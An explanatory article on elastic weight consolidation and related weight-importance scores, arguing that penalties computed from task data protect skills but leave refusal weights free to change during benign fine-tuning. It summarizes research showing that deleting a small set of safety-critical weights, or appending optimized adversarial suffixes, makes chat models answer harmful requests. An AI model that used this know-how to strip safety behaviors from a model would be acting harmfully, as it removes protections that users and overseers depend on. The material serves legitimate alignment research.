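# Why importance-weighted parameter protection guards task skills but not safety behaviors

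## What importance-weighted parameter protection is

Importance-weighted parameter protection is a family of methods for training a neural network on something new without losing what it could do before. Each method scores every parameter, or adjustable number, in the network by how much the old behavior depends on it, then keeps the high-scoring parameters near their old values while the rest adapt. The best-known versions were developed in 2016 and 2017 to help small networks learn a series of image-recognition tasks or video games. People now use the same methods when retraining large language models, which have safety behaviors to preserve as well as skills.

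A developer trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests. A company then trains it a little further on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, to improve its arithmetic. Nothing in the data concerns crime, weapons or refusal, but afterwards the model answers some harmful requests that it used to refuse. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports this experiment on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both became substantially less safe, though the loss was smaller than training on harmful material causes. An engineer who knows the older literature might try importance-weighted protection, which scores how much each weight matters and keeps the important ones from changing. Whether this preserves the refusals depends on what the scores measure.

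### Weights, loss and forgetting

A language model does a long series of arithmetic operations to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The constants in that arithmetic are called weights, or parameters, and even a small model has billions of them. Most are stored in large tables called weight matrices. A layer multiplies its input numbers by the entries in a weight matrix and adds up the products.

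Training sets the model's weights. The developer gives the model a text with a known continuation and computes the loss, a number that is low when the model gave the true next token a high probability. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient has one entry for each weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Training lowers each weight slightly if its entry is positive and raises it slightly if its entry is negative, then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

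Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on an already trained model with a smaller, more specific set of examples. The loss normally counts only the answer tokens. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the objective as the sum of the log-probabilities of all answer tokens across the training pairs, each given the question and the answer so far.

Their paper introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common fine-tuning method that needs relatively little memory and compute. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, and the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. With d and k at 4,096 and r at 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared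 with 16.8 million in W₀. Fine-tuning can still change the model's behavior while W₀ stays fixed, because the layer's output depends on the sum W₀ + BA and training changes BA.

The fine-tuning loss doesn't measure old abilities. If an update that helps with word problems also damages French grammar, the damage doesn't raise the loss, so training doesn't push later updates to repair it. Researchers call an abrupt decline of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

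A model can forget behaviors such as refusal and honesty. Refusal means declining a harmful request. Honesty here means recognizing what one does not know and saying so. If a user asks for the birthplace of a person who never existed, an honest model replies that it does not know of any such person.

Researchers usually measure refusal by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests and reporting the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that it answers instead of refusing. A lower ASR is safer. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and counted an attack as successful when the reply lacked the stock phrases of a refusal. This rule is crude because it counts a rambling non-answer as a successful attack if it lacks a phrase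 like "I am sorry". They report separate ASRs for the same model under ordinary use, with requests that end in a string of characters optimized to break the refusal, and with an attacker who manipulates how the model picks its tokens.

### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

Most later work in this area builds on elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or uses it as a baseline. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They observed that a large network can perform a task equally well with many settings of its weights, so some setting that is good at a new task B probably lies close to the one found by training on an old task A. The difficulty is staying in the region that is good for A when A's data is no longer available.

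Write θ for the whole list of weights, θᵢ for weight number i, and θ∗ for the values at the end of training on A. The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. For two tasks, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − constant

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The second is the logarithm of the old task's posterior: how probable each setting of the weights is once the data of task A are in. Everything that A has to contribute sits in this term. The constant does not depend on θ, so training can ignore it. (Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, whose derivation is the easiest to follow, notes that Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote the constant incorrectly, to no effect.)

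Nobody can compute that posterior for a network of any size, so EWC puts something simpler in its place. Training on A has ended at or near a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Close to such a point the slope contributes nothing, and the leading term is the curvature:

−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ∗)ᵀ H (θ − θ∗) + constant

H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describe how fast the slope changes as one weight or a pair of weights moves. A quadratic in the log-probability is a bell curve in the probability, so this step replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian centered on θ∗. This is called the Laplace approximation, and Aich (2021) writes out the intermediate algebra in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*. The bell is narrow where the curvature is high, so a small displacement there makes the model much worse at task A, while in directions with curvature close to zero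 the bell is wide and the weights can move further with little effect on the task.

The Hessian is itself too expensive. Huszár's next step replaces it with N × F, where N is the number of examples in A and F is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the model's output probabilities change when its weights change slightly. The replacement assumes that the model predicts task A almost perfectly. Its attraction is cost, because F needs only first derivatives, which training software computes anyway. Even so, the full table for a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one value per weight, and sets the rest to zero. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition of each value, which in slightly simpler notation is

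Fᵢ = average over x and y of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)², taken at θ = θ∗

Here x runs over inputs from the old task, and y runs over the answers the model itself would give, weighted by their probabilities. Many programs use only the recorded answer, a shortcut called the "empirical Fisher". Keeping only the diagonal of the table misses cases where changing two weights together does more damage than the sum of the damage from changing each alone.

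Finally, EWC replaces the sample size N with a number λ that the user sets. The loss during training on task B becomes

L(θ) = loss on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)²

The bracket is the distance that weight i has moved from its old value. Squaring it makes the penalty the same in either direction and disproportionately larger for large moves. Fᵢ sets the strength of the penalty for each weight, λ scales the penalty for all weights, and the sum runs over all the weights. With λ at 100, a move of 0.1 adds a penalty of 2 for a weight with a Fisher value of 4, and 0.005 for a weight with a Fisher value of 0.01. The derivative of each term is λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ), which produces a pull toward the old value that grows in proportion to the distance. A spring pulls in the same way, which is why the method is called "elastic".

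A single weight shows what λ trades off. Suppose that the new task alone would put the weight at the value b, and that the new task's loss around b has curvature a. The combined loss is then lowest at

θᵢ = (a·b + λFᵢ·θ∗ᵢ) / (a + λFᵢ)

which is a weighted average of the value that suits the new task and the old value. If λFᵢ equals a, the weight stops halfway. If λFᵢ is nine times a, it covers a tenth of the distance. If Fᵢ is zero it goes all the way to b, and no choice of λ will stop it. Raising λ strengthens the protection of weights that already have a score. It does nothing for a weight that the scoring missed.

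### How the penalty behaved in its first tests

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a standard series of tasks in which a network recognizes handwritten digits whose pixels have been shuffled, with a different fixed shuffle for each task. With plain training on the second task, the network forgot much of the first. A penalty that held all weights equally preserved the first task better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With Fisher values in the penalty, the network learned the second task well and kept the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication that reuses the title *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also found much less forgetting, with slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

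Atari games were a harder test. Under ordinary training, a single network trained on ten games in turn never learned to play more than one of them. With EWC it learned several, although its total score stayed below that of ten separate networks. To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. Noise that fell mainly on weights with low Fisher values hurt less than noise spread evenly, so the values do carry information about importance. They then restricted the noise to changes that, according to the Fisher estimate, should not have affected the output at all, but it did as much damage as the low-Fisher noise. They concluded that the method underestimates the uncertainty about which weights are unimportant, and that this is probably its chief limitation.

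The strength λ has no natural scale. The Atari experiments used 400, while *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), which runs EWC as a baseline for language models, uses the equivalent of 1 in the formula above (it reports 0.5 because its formula omits the factor of ½). Van de Ven found that the best λ can differ by orders of magnitude between programs that compute the Fisher values differently, and advises against copying it from another paper. A weak result for EWC may therefore be due only to a λ copied from other work.

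A chat model has usually gone through several stages of training before a user fine-tunes it, so the penalty has to account for several earlier tasks. For the third task onward, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a separate penalty for each old task, anchored at the weights the network had after that task. Huszár showed that this counts the earliest data twice, because the weights after the second task already reflect a pull toward the solution for the first. A consistent derivation gives one penalty, anchored at the most recent weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together.

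### Other ways to score a weight

The quadratic penalty works with any non-negative score in place of Fᵢ. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) writes it with a general importance Ωᵢ and treats the established methods as different choices of Ωᵢ. Three of the scores below, including the Fisher value, come from the literature on forgetting. SNIP and Wanda come from pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller, and researchers later used them to locate behaviors inside chat models.

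| Score | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher value (EWC) | How sharply the output probabilities change with the weight | Old inputs, gradients at the final weights |
| Synaptic Intelligence | How much the weight's movement lowered the loss during training | A record of the training run itself |
| Memory Aware Synapses | How much the output changes with the weight | Any inputs, gradients, no answers |
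| SNIP | How much the loss would change without the weight | Inputs with answers, gradients |
| Wanda | How much the weight contributes to its layer's output | Any inputs, no gradients |

Synaptic Intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, keeps accounts while the old task is still in training. At every step it multiplies the gradient for weight i by the distance the weight moved in that step. The running total, with its sign reversed, is ωᵢ, the part of the overall fall in the loss that belongs to weight i. The importance score divides this by the square of the total distance Δᵢ that the weight traveled, plus a small constant ξ that prevents division by zero:

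Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

If two weights each lowered the loss by 0.02, but one moved by 0.1 and the other by 1, dividing by the squared distance gives them scores of about 2 and 0.02. A large reduction in loss over a short distance suggests steep curvature, and the division produces the kind of coefficient that a quadratic penalty needs. Each weight's contribution has to be recorded from the start of training, so nobody can reconstruct these records from a finished model file.

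Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, raised a related objection. A pretrained network may rely on a weight in a later task without changing it much, in which case Synaptic Intelligence underestimates the weight's importance. Their method measures importance from the network's output instead of the loss. It computes the gradient of the output vector's squared length with respect to each weight, then averages the size of that gradient over the inputs. This avoids a problem with the loss gradient, which is nearly zero close to a minimum of the loss and so gives little information about importance.

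The calculation doesn't use correct answers, so it can run on unlabeled inputs. Aljundi and colleagues regard this as a way to decide what a system may forget. They give the example of a surveillance camera that always films under the same conditions and doesn't need to remember how to handle others. The protection covers the kinds of input that the user sampled densely, while weights that serve only other inputs get low scores and stay free to change.

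SNIP estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were removed. Removing a weight w changes it by −w, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss responds, so the score is the absolute value of w × ∂L/∂w. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) introduced the score to prune networks before training, using a single batch of roughly a hundred examples. Wei and colleagues applied it to trained chat models, but they take the absolute value for each example before averaging, so that examples with opposite gradients do not cancel out.

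*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents Wanda, which scores weights without using gradients. It multiplies the size of each weight by the overall size of the input that passes through it, measured over a sample of text. Suppose a neuron adds two products. One weight is 0.1 and receives inputs of around 50, and the other is 1 and receives inputs of around 1. The smaller weight contributes about five times as much to the sum, but a rule based on weight size alone would delete it first. Inputs of such unequal size are common in large language models, so accounting for them matters there. Wanda needs one pass through the model, but its score reflects only a weight's effect on the output of its layer, not whether that output affects the final answer.

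Fisher values and Memory Aware Synapses estimate the effect of small changes to a weight, and Synaptic Intelligence adds up the effects of small changes over a training run. The pruning scores, SNIP and Wanda, instead estimate the effect of deleting a weight. Both assign zero to a weight that is already zero, even if changing it during fine-tuning would strongly affect the model. Fine-tuning shifts weights and rarely deletes them, so a score that works for pruning does not necessarily identify the right weights to protect.

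### Penalties and freezing

A penalty is a soft constraint, so a weight with a high score can still move if the move lowers the new task's loss by more than it raises the penalty. How far it moves depends on λ. Freezing is a hard constraint that blocks all updates to a set of weights the user picks, so they keep exactly the same values to the end of training. Zenke and colleagues describe freezing as the simplest of the remedies that don't change the loss function, and mention a milder version that lowers the learning rate for layers the old and new tasks share.

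Freezing is equivalent to setting the EWC penalty strength to infinity for some weights and zero for the rest. It therefore needs a cutoff, such as the top 1% or 10% of scores, and a weight just below the cutoff gets no protection. A penalty needs no cutoff, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular weight will stay close to its original value. Both techniques directly constrain only the model's weights, in the expectation that this will preserve its behavior.

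Protecting weights is more complicated under LoRA, which changes the model's behavior while freezing every original weight. Protecting entry (i, j) of a weight matrix then means restraining entry (i, j) of the product BA, which is the difference between the effective weight and its original value. Restraining the individual entries of B and A is a different constraint, because each entry of B affects a whole row of the matrix and each entry of A affects a whole column.

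### The choices behind every score

Lee and colleagues observe that the dataset and the loss function together define the task, and that a score computed from both identifies the connections that matter for that task. This applies well beyond pruning, because a weight is important only for some behavior, on some examples, by some measure, and whoever runs the method has to choose all three.

Measuring how important each weight is starts with choosing the examples to measure it on. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this choice explicit. It computes Fisher information on a reference distribution that represents the capability the model must retain, though it uses the result to select training documents, not to penalize weights. Wei and colleagues built two collections of examples for one family of chat models. The first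 contains ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public instruction dataset, with everything related to safety filtered out. The second pairs harmful requests from AdvBench with the model's refusals. Every weight gets a score from each collection, and a weight can rank high on one and low on the other.

The loss determines what counts as a change. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, shows that EWC with recorded answers constrains, to a first approximation, the loss on each old example to stay the same. He proposes first stating what new training must preserve and then deriving the penalty from that. Synaptic Intelligence uses whatever loss the model was trained on. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) combines this method with replay of stored old examples,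 so the scores generally reflect each weight's contribution to progress on the old and new material together.

A language model makes many predictions per example, so the importance score also depends on which tokens are counted. Wei and colleagues counted only the tokens in the response, not those in the user's request. For refusals, they prepared one version of the data with the whole response and another with only its opening judgment, such as "I am sorry", because those first words strongly influence the rest. A score from the whole response also reflects the weights that produce the polite explanation after the refusal.

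Approximating the importance of each weight also requires choosing how many examples to average over and whether to compute the Fisher values from the model's own answers or the recorded ones. Another choice is whether to ignore interactions between weights, which nearly everyone does to reduce computation.

The last choice is how to enforce the scores. A penalty needs a value for λ, while a freeze needs a cutoff and a group of weights to rank. Sun and colleagues rank each weight only against others that feed the same output, which make up one row of the weight matrix. This worked consistently better than ranking across a whole layer when they pruned language models, but they saw no such pattern in image classifiers. Even starting from the same scores, freezing the top 5% of every row and freezing the top 5% of the whole model protect different sets of weights.

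## What a penalty computed from task data protects and what it leaves free

Most experiments on importance-weighted protection score each weight's importance on an old task, train on a new one and then test the model on the old task again, so the scores and the test use the same kind of data. Under these conditions EWC usually reduces forgetting, but the amount varies widely. On language models, results have ranged from nearly complete retention to almost no benefit.

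### Retention in image networks

Before EWC, researchers training a network on several sets of shuffled digits in a row relied on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues report that this gave reasonable results on two sets at most. With EWC, their network learned many sets in sequence with only a modest rise in error.

Van de Ven measured the benefit by splitting each of two image collections into five tasks of two classes and training a network on one task at a time. EWC raised the final accuracy from 85.4% without protection to 99.1% on handwritten digits, and from 69.5% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. These are averages over 30 runs, so luck does not explain the difference, but the EWC figures use the best λ from a wide search. Someone who cannot test λ on the old tasks would probably do worse.

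Both tests are easier because the network has a separate output layer for each task and knows which one to use, so it only has to choose between two classes. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) ran EWC under this condition and two harder ones in *Fishers for Free?*. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy without protection, then with EWC.

| Benchmark | Network knows the task | Task unknown, same labels for all tasks | Network must choose among all classes |
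|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in five pairs | 95.9 → 99.6 | 56.6 → 65.8 | 19.9 → 19.2 |
| Shuffled digits | 78.2 → 94.6 | 80.2 → 94.6 | 46.7 → 48.3 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs in ten groups | 61.8 → 76.0 | 16.0 → 18.8 | 5.9 → 5.8 |

EWC helped every time the network knew the task, but made almost no difference when the network had to choose among all classes. A network that recognized only the last pair of digits it learned would score 20% on all ten. A chat model is closer to the harder conditions, because all its abilities share one vocabulary of output tokens and nobody tells it which ability a request calls for. The benefit also depends on how much the network forgets without EWC. On the paired digits, EWC added 13.7 points in van de Ven's experiment and 3.7 in Li and colleagues' experiment, mainly because the unprotected networks had different accuracies.

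Liu and Chang ran EWC on three collections of photographs, making the network choose among all classes, and found very low retention, with final accuracy between 3.7% and 20.8%. They report no unprotected runs, so it is unclear whether EWC helped. They then changed how the importance scores were computed but kept the same quadratic penalty. In one setting this raised final accuracy from 5.8% to 58.9%, so the original scores caused much of the failure.

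A similar pattern appeared in a model that takes both images and text and was trained on four datasets in turn. On one of these, NLVR2, the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true. With ordinary EWC, it reached 72.9% accuracy on this task but fell to 52.1% after two more tasks. Guessing gives 50%, so the model had lost 91% of its gain over guessing. With the new scores, it finished at 66.5%. Accuracy on the earliest dataset, which consists of questions about images, fell from about 68% to 18.7% with ordinary EWC and to 33.6% with the new scores.

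### Retention in language models

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) tested EWC on fact-checking language models. The models were trained to judge whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim, but they often relied on the wording of the claim alone. Fine-tuning on about 700 examples, in which one passage supports a claim and another refutes it, reduced this reliance but damaged the original skill. Without a penalty, the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, fell from 86.9% to 78.8% on the original test. It fell to 79.9% with a uniform penalty, which holds every weight equally, and to 82.2% with EWC. EWC prevented about 40% of the loss but lowered accuracy on the new examples by two points. In all four models tested, it kept more of the original skill than either alternative.

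Another experiment by Thorne and Vlachos resembles the loss of refusals more closely. They fine-tuned a model that classifies pairs of sentences into three categories, using only examples whose correct answer was "contradiction". Without EWC, the model learned to give that answer to everything, and its accuracy on the original test fell almost to chance. With a suitable penalty, it learned the new examples nearly perfectly and lost less of the old skill. A benign fine-tuning set in which the model complies with every request also shows only one kind of response. But Thorne and Vlachos computed their importance scores from the original data, which contained all three answers, so the equivalent for a chat model would be data that contains refusals.

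Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) obtained the most encouraging result on a chat model in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*. They trained all the weights of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 on Lithuanian web pages. To protect its English abilities, they computed Fisher values from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and tried values of λ from zero to 10¹². With no penalty, the model's performance dropped sharply, including on the word problems in GSM8K. With EWC, it kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks, though GSM8K needed a λ above a million. When λ was above about 10¹¹, the model barely changed.

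In this case the scores protected skills well outside the data they came from. MMLU has some multiple-choice mathematics but no worked solutions to word problems, and the seven benchmarks also covered reading comprehension and common sense. One of these, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, which is related to honesty but differs from admitting ignorance. Šliogeris and colleagues did not test a uniform penalty, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the protection came from the Fisher values and how much from keeping the whole model close to its old weights.

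*Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* reports a larger test with results much less favorable to EWC. It compares EWC with unprotected training on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on eight tasks in three different orders. The tasks include science questions, meeting summaries, arithmetic and code completion. Across the twelve combinations of model and task order, EWC raised the average final score on these tasks by 2.4 points. The effect ranged from a 6.3-point loss to a 16.8-point gain, and EWC scored lower than unprotected training in four of the twelve combinations.

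The same experiments also measured performance on GSM8K and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, neither of which was in the training sequence. EWC barely helped on either. In the first task order, Llama-3-8B finished with 2.9% on GSM8K without protection and 3.3% with EWC, and it solved no HumanEval problems with or without it. Plain LoRA, which uses no importance scores, still scored 44.2% on GSM8K and 28.1% on HumanEval. Having arithmetic and code in the training sequence did not preserve these related skills, whereas exam questions had been enough to preserve GSM8K in the Lithuanian experiment.

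The strength of the penalty may explain much of this difference. These runs used the equivalent of λ = 1, while Šliogeris and colleagues needed a λ above one million to preserve GSM8K performance, and Thorne and Vlachos used ten million. Values of λ from different papers are not strictly comparable, but a millionfold difference is hard to dismiss. Standard EWC also leaves pretraining skills unprotected while the model learns its first task, because there is no earlier task from which to compute parameter importance.

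A user who computes the importance scores from the old task and tunes λ can expect to prevent much of the forgetting, but seldom all of it. An untuned λ may give no benefit. The penalty protects skills outside the scoring data even less predictably, and that data usually doesn't cover refusal.

### Damage on one set of examples, penalty on another

Write Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and let S be a behavior such as refusal, represented by a set of harmful requests. One way to measure the damage to S is to compare the model's answers to these requests before and after the change:

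D_S = average over x and y of [log p(y | x, θ∗) − log p(y | x, θ∗ + Δθ)]

Here x runs over the requests and y over the old model's own answers, weighted by their probabilities. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so it has a minimum at Δθ = 0. As in the derivation of EWC, the curvature is then the leading term, and here it is exactly the Fisher information computed on the harmful requests:

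D_S ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F_S Δθ

The rise in the ordinary loss on recorded refusals has the same form if the model already predicts those refusals well. Both expressions hold only near the old weights, and fine-tuning can move the weights outside that range.

*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the EWC penalty in this form too, with the full Fisher matrix of an earlier task. If F_T is the matrix computed on task examples, the penalty is

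(λ/2) Δθᵀ F_T Δθ

F_S and F_T use the same model, weights and formula, and differ only in the inputs over which the formula averages. Scores from word problems therefore estimate how much a change to the weights would disturb the answers to word problems. They provide information about refusals only to the extent that the same changes disturb both.

With one Fisher value per weight, moving weight i does ½ F_S,i Δθᵢ² of damage to refusal and adds a penalty of (λ/2) F_T,i Δθᵢ². The damage per unit of penalty is therefore F_S,i / (λF_T,i). If F_T,i is close to zero while F_S,i is large, training can damage refusal a lot while adding almost no penalty. If F_T,i is large while F_S,i is close to zero, the penalty does not harm refusal, but it is wasteful because it restrains a weight that refusal does not need.

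### A two-weight example

Suppose a model has only two weights, both starting at 0. Weight 1 matters mainly to the old task and weight 2 mainly to safety:

F_T = (10, 0.01) and F_S = (0.1, 8)

The new task would like both weights to be 1, so its loss is ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)². This loss is 1 at the start. With λ = 1, the earlier formula for where a penalized weight stops reduces to

θᵢ = 1 / (1 + Fᵢ)

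When the penalty uses task scores, weight 1 ends at 1/11 (0.091) and weight 2 at 1/1.01 (0.990). This raises the safety loss by ½(0.1 × 0.091² + 8 × 0.990²), or 3.92. The table gives the results for each choice of scores.

| Scores in the penalty | θ₁ | θ₂ | Rise in task loss | Rise in safety loss | New-task loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5.01 | 4.05 | 0 |
| F_T | 0.091 | 0.990 | 0.046 | 3.92 | 0.41 |
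| F_S | 0.909 | 0.111 | 4.13 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| F_T + F_S | 0.090 | 0.111 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.81 |

The penalty based on F_T prevents 99% of the damage to the old task but only 3% of the damage to safety. An engineer who tested only the old task would conclude that the protection had worked. The penalty based on F_S protects safety but leaves the old task largely unprotected. Adding the two sets of scores protects both behaviors, but the new-task loss falls only from 1 to 0.81 because neither weight can move far. A large network may have many weights that matter little to either behavior, and the hope is that the new task can use those.

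Raising λ can compensate for poor scores as long as they are not exactly zero. With F_T alone and λ = 800, weight 2 stops at 0.111 and the safety loss rises by only 0.049. But weight 1 is practically fixed and the new-task loss ends at 0.89, so the model learns less than it did with the combined scores for the same level of safety. A very large λ may have had some of this effect in the Lithuanian experiment, where the penalty was strong enough to preserve skills that MMLU hardly covers.

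### When task scores would protect refusal anyway

Task scores protect refusal if refusal and the task depend on the same weights. To refuse a request, a model has to understand it and write a grammatical reply. The weights used for this also serve ordinary questions, so they should score highly on ordinary data. In the extreme case, F_S is a multiple of F_T, and any penalty that protects the task protects refusal in proportion.

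Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher values of two digit tasks to see whether the tasks relied on the same weights. When the tasks differed only in a small shuffled square in the middle of the image, they relied on similar weights throughout the network. When the shuffle covered nearly the whole image, the tasks used more separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, because both used the same ten digit labels. Refusals and ordinary answers share an input language and an output vocabulary, so they probably rely on some of the same weights, but only measurements on chat models can establish how much they overlap.

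An experiment in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* gives direct evidence that scores from general text can protect a specific skill. The method divides each weight matrix into components, each linking one input direction to one output direction. It then uses 30,000 samples of web text and Python code to estimate how much updating each component would change the layer's output. The estimate for a weight change ΔW is the average of ‖ΔWx‖² over the layer's inputs x, which is again quadratic in ΔW.

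To test the estimates, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the eight tasks three times. They let the same number of components change direction each time, but chose components for which the estimated damage from doing so was high, medium or low. Accuracy on GSM8K afterwards was 2.7% for the high-damage components, 44.1% for the medium and 51.4% for the low. The estimates identified changes that would nearly eliminate the model's ability to solve word problems, even though they were computed from a general sample of data. Estimates from such a sample could also help protect refusal if it relies on components that are active in ordinary text.

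Task scores also protect refusal if the scoring data contains refusals. Fisher values are averages over examples, so if a share p of the examples are harmful requests, the penalty uses (1 − p)F_T + pF_S. In the two-weight example with λ = 1, replacing 1% of the task examples with harmful requests reduces the rise in safety loss only from 3.92 to 3.37. Replacing 10% lowers it to 1.22, and replacing half lowers it to 0.16. A few refusals in a large instruction dataset may therefore have little effect unless λ is high.

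Even a large mismatch between F_T and F_S does harm only if the new training moves the mismatched weights. The gradient for a weight is its input multiplied by the effect of its output on the loss. Suppose a neuron is active only on harmful requests. The weights that carry its signal onward receive an input of zero on every word problem, so their task scores are exactly zero. Fine-tuning on more word problems also gives these weights a gradient of zero, so they don't move even without a penalty. They are at risk when new data activates the neuron, as could happen with a fine-tuning set that includes some harmful requests with compliant answers.

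Benign data can still move weights whose gradients are small but not zero. Most developers train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. As Li and colleagues explain, these optimizers use a running average of each weight's squared gradient to normalize its updates. A weight with consistently small gradients can therefore move about as far as one with large gradients. If that weight's task score is also small, the EWC penalty does little to limit its movement.

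The argument from the two Fisher matrices shows that a gap in protection is possible, but not how large it is. The two-weight example uses invented values for a model in which safety and the old task depend on almost entirely different weights. To find out where a real chat model falls between that case and complete sharing, researchers would need to compute both sets of scores on the same model, fine-tune it under a task-derived penalty, and count how many harmful requests it then answers. The two recent language-model experiments included instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models but reported results only for skills and knowledge.

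## Which weights carry refusal and how far they overlap with task weights

In 2024, Wei and colleagues scored the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat by their importance to refusal and to ordinary tasks. They then deleted selected weights and measured how refusal and task accuracy changed. About half of the weights that scored highest for refusal also scored highest for ordinary tasks. Deleting only the other half made the models answer most harmful requests.

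The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single entry of a weight matrix, so "3% of neurons" means 3% of individual weights. Most researchers use the word for a unit with a whole row of incoming weights.

### Subtracting task weights from safety weights

Wei and colleagues computed SNIP scores from 128 refusals and, separately, from 128 answers to ordinary instructions. In each row of each weight matrix, they listed the top q% of weights by safety score and struck out any that were also in the top p% by task score:

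S(p, q) = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for tasks)

They set the weights left on the list to zero and tested the model. Task accuracy is the average over six multiple-choice tests with two or four options per question. Before any deletion, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 58% on these tests and had an ASR of zero under ordinary use. The table shows four of the deletions they tried on this model.

| Safety list (q) | Task list struck out (p) | Weights deleted | ASR, ordinary use | ASR, optimized suffix | Task accuracy |
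|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | Top 1% | 0.63% | 10% | 97% | 54% |
| Top 3% | Top 7% | 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 58% |
| Top 5% | Top 6% | 2.10% | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| Top 5% | Top 5% | 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 51% |

Deleting 2.41% of the weights removed nearly all ordinary refusals. Wei and colleagues describe the model's usefulness as mostly intact, which is a little generous. Guessing would score about 38% on the six tests, so the fall from 58% to 51% erased about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Deleting 0.86% of the weights did not measurably reduce usefulness, but the model still refused 94% of plain harmful requests and complied mainly with requests that ended in an optimized string.

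When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction and deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Refusals also disappeared, but the model may have been writing gibberish, which their phrase-matching rule counts as a successful attack. The model therefore seems to need these weights for language in general.

The table also shows that about half of the top safety weights were also top task weights. Subtracting the top 5% of task weights from the top 5% of safety weights left 2.41% of all weights. If the two rankings were unrelated, only one in twenty of the top safety weights would be on both lists. The rankings also appear related at the low end. Deleting the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores kept accuracy above 50%, whereas deleting a random 10% pushed it below 50%. A score computed only from refusals is therefore quite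 informative about which weights ordinary tasks can spare.

Wei and colleagues found that the two top-5% lists overlap less in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, than in the attention parts, which move information between tokens. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, so much of what a task-based score misses is probably there.

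Refusal and task skill may be easier to separate by directions in a layer's output than by single weights. Wei and colleagues also tested such directions, each of which is a fixed combination of output numbers. For each weight matrix, they found the six most important directions for refusals, subtracted any part that lay along the 96 most important directions for ordinary instructions, and removed what remained from the matrix. The ASR under ordinary use rose to 71%, and accuracy stayed at 58%. Deleting single weights lowered accuracy by five points for about the same ASR. The cleaner separation by direction is a disadvantage for any method that keeps one importance value per weight.

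### What a task-based score would protect

Freezing the top 5% of weights in each row of Llama-2-7B-chat by task score would also freeze about half of the top safety weights. The other half could still change, and deleting that half raised the ASR from zero to 92%. Task and safety weights therefore overlap only partly in real chat models, so protecting task weights gives refusal some protection but leaves other weights it needs free to change.

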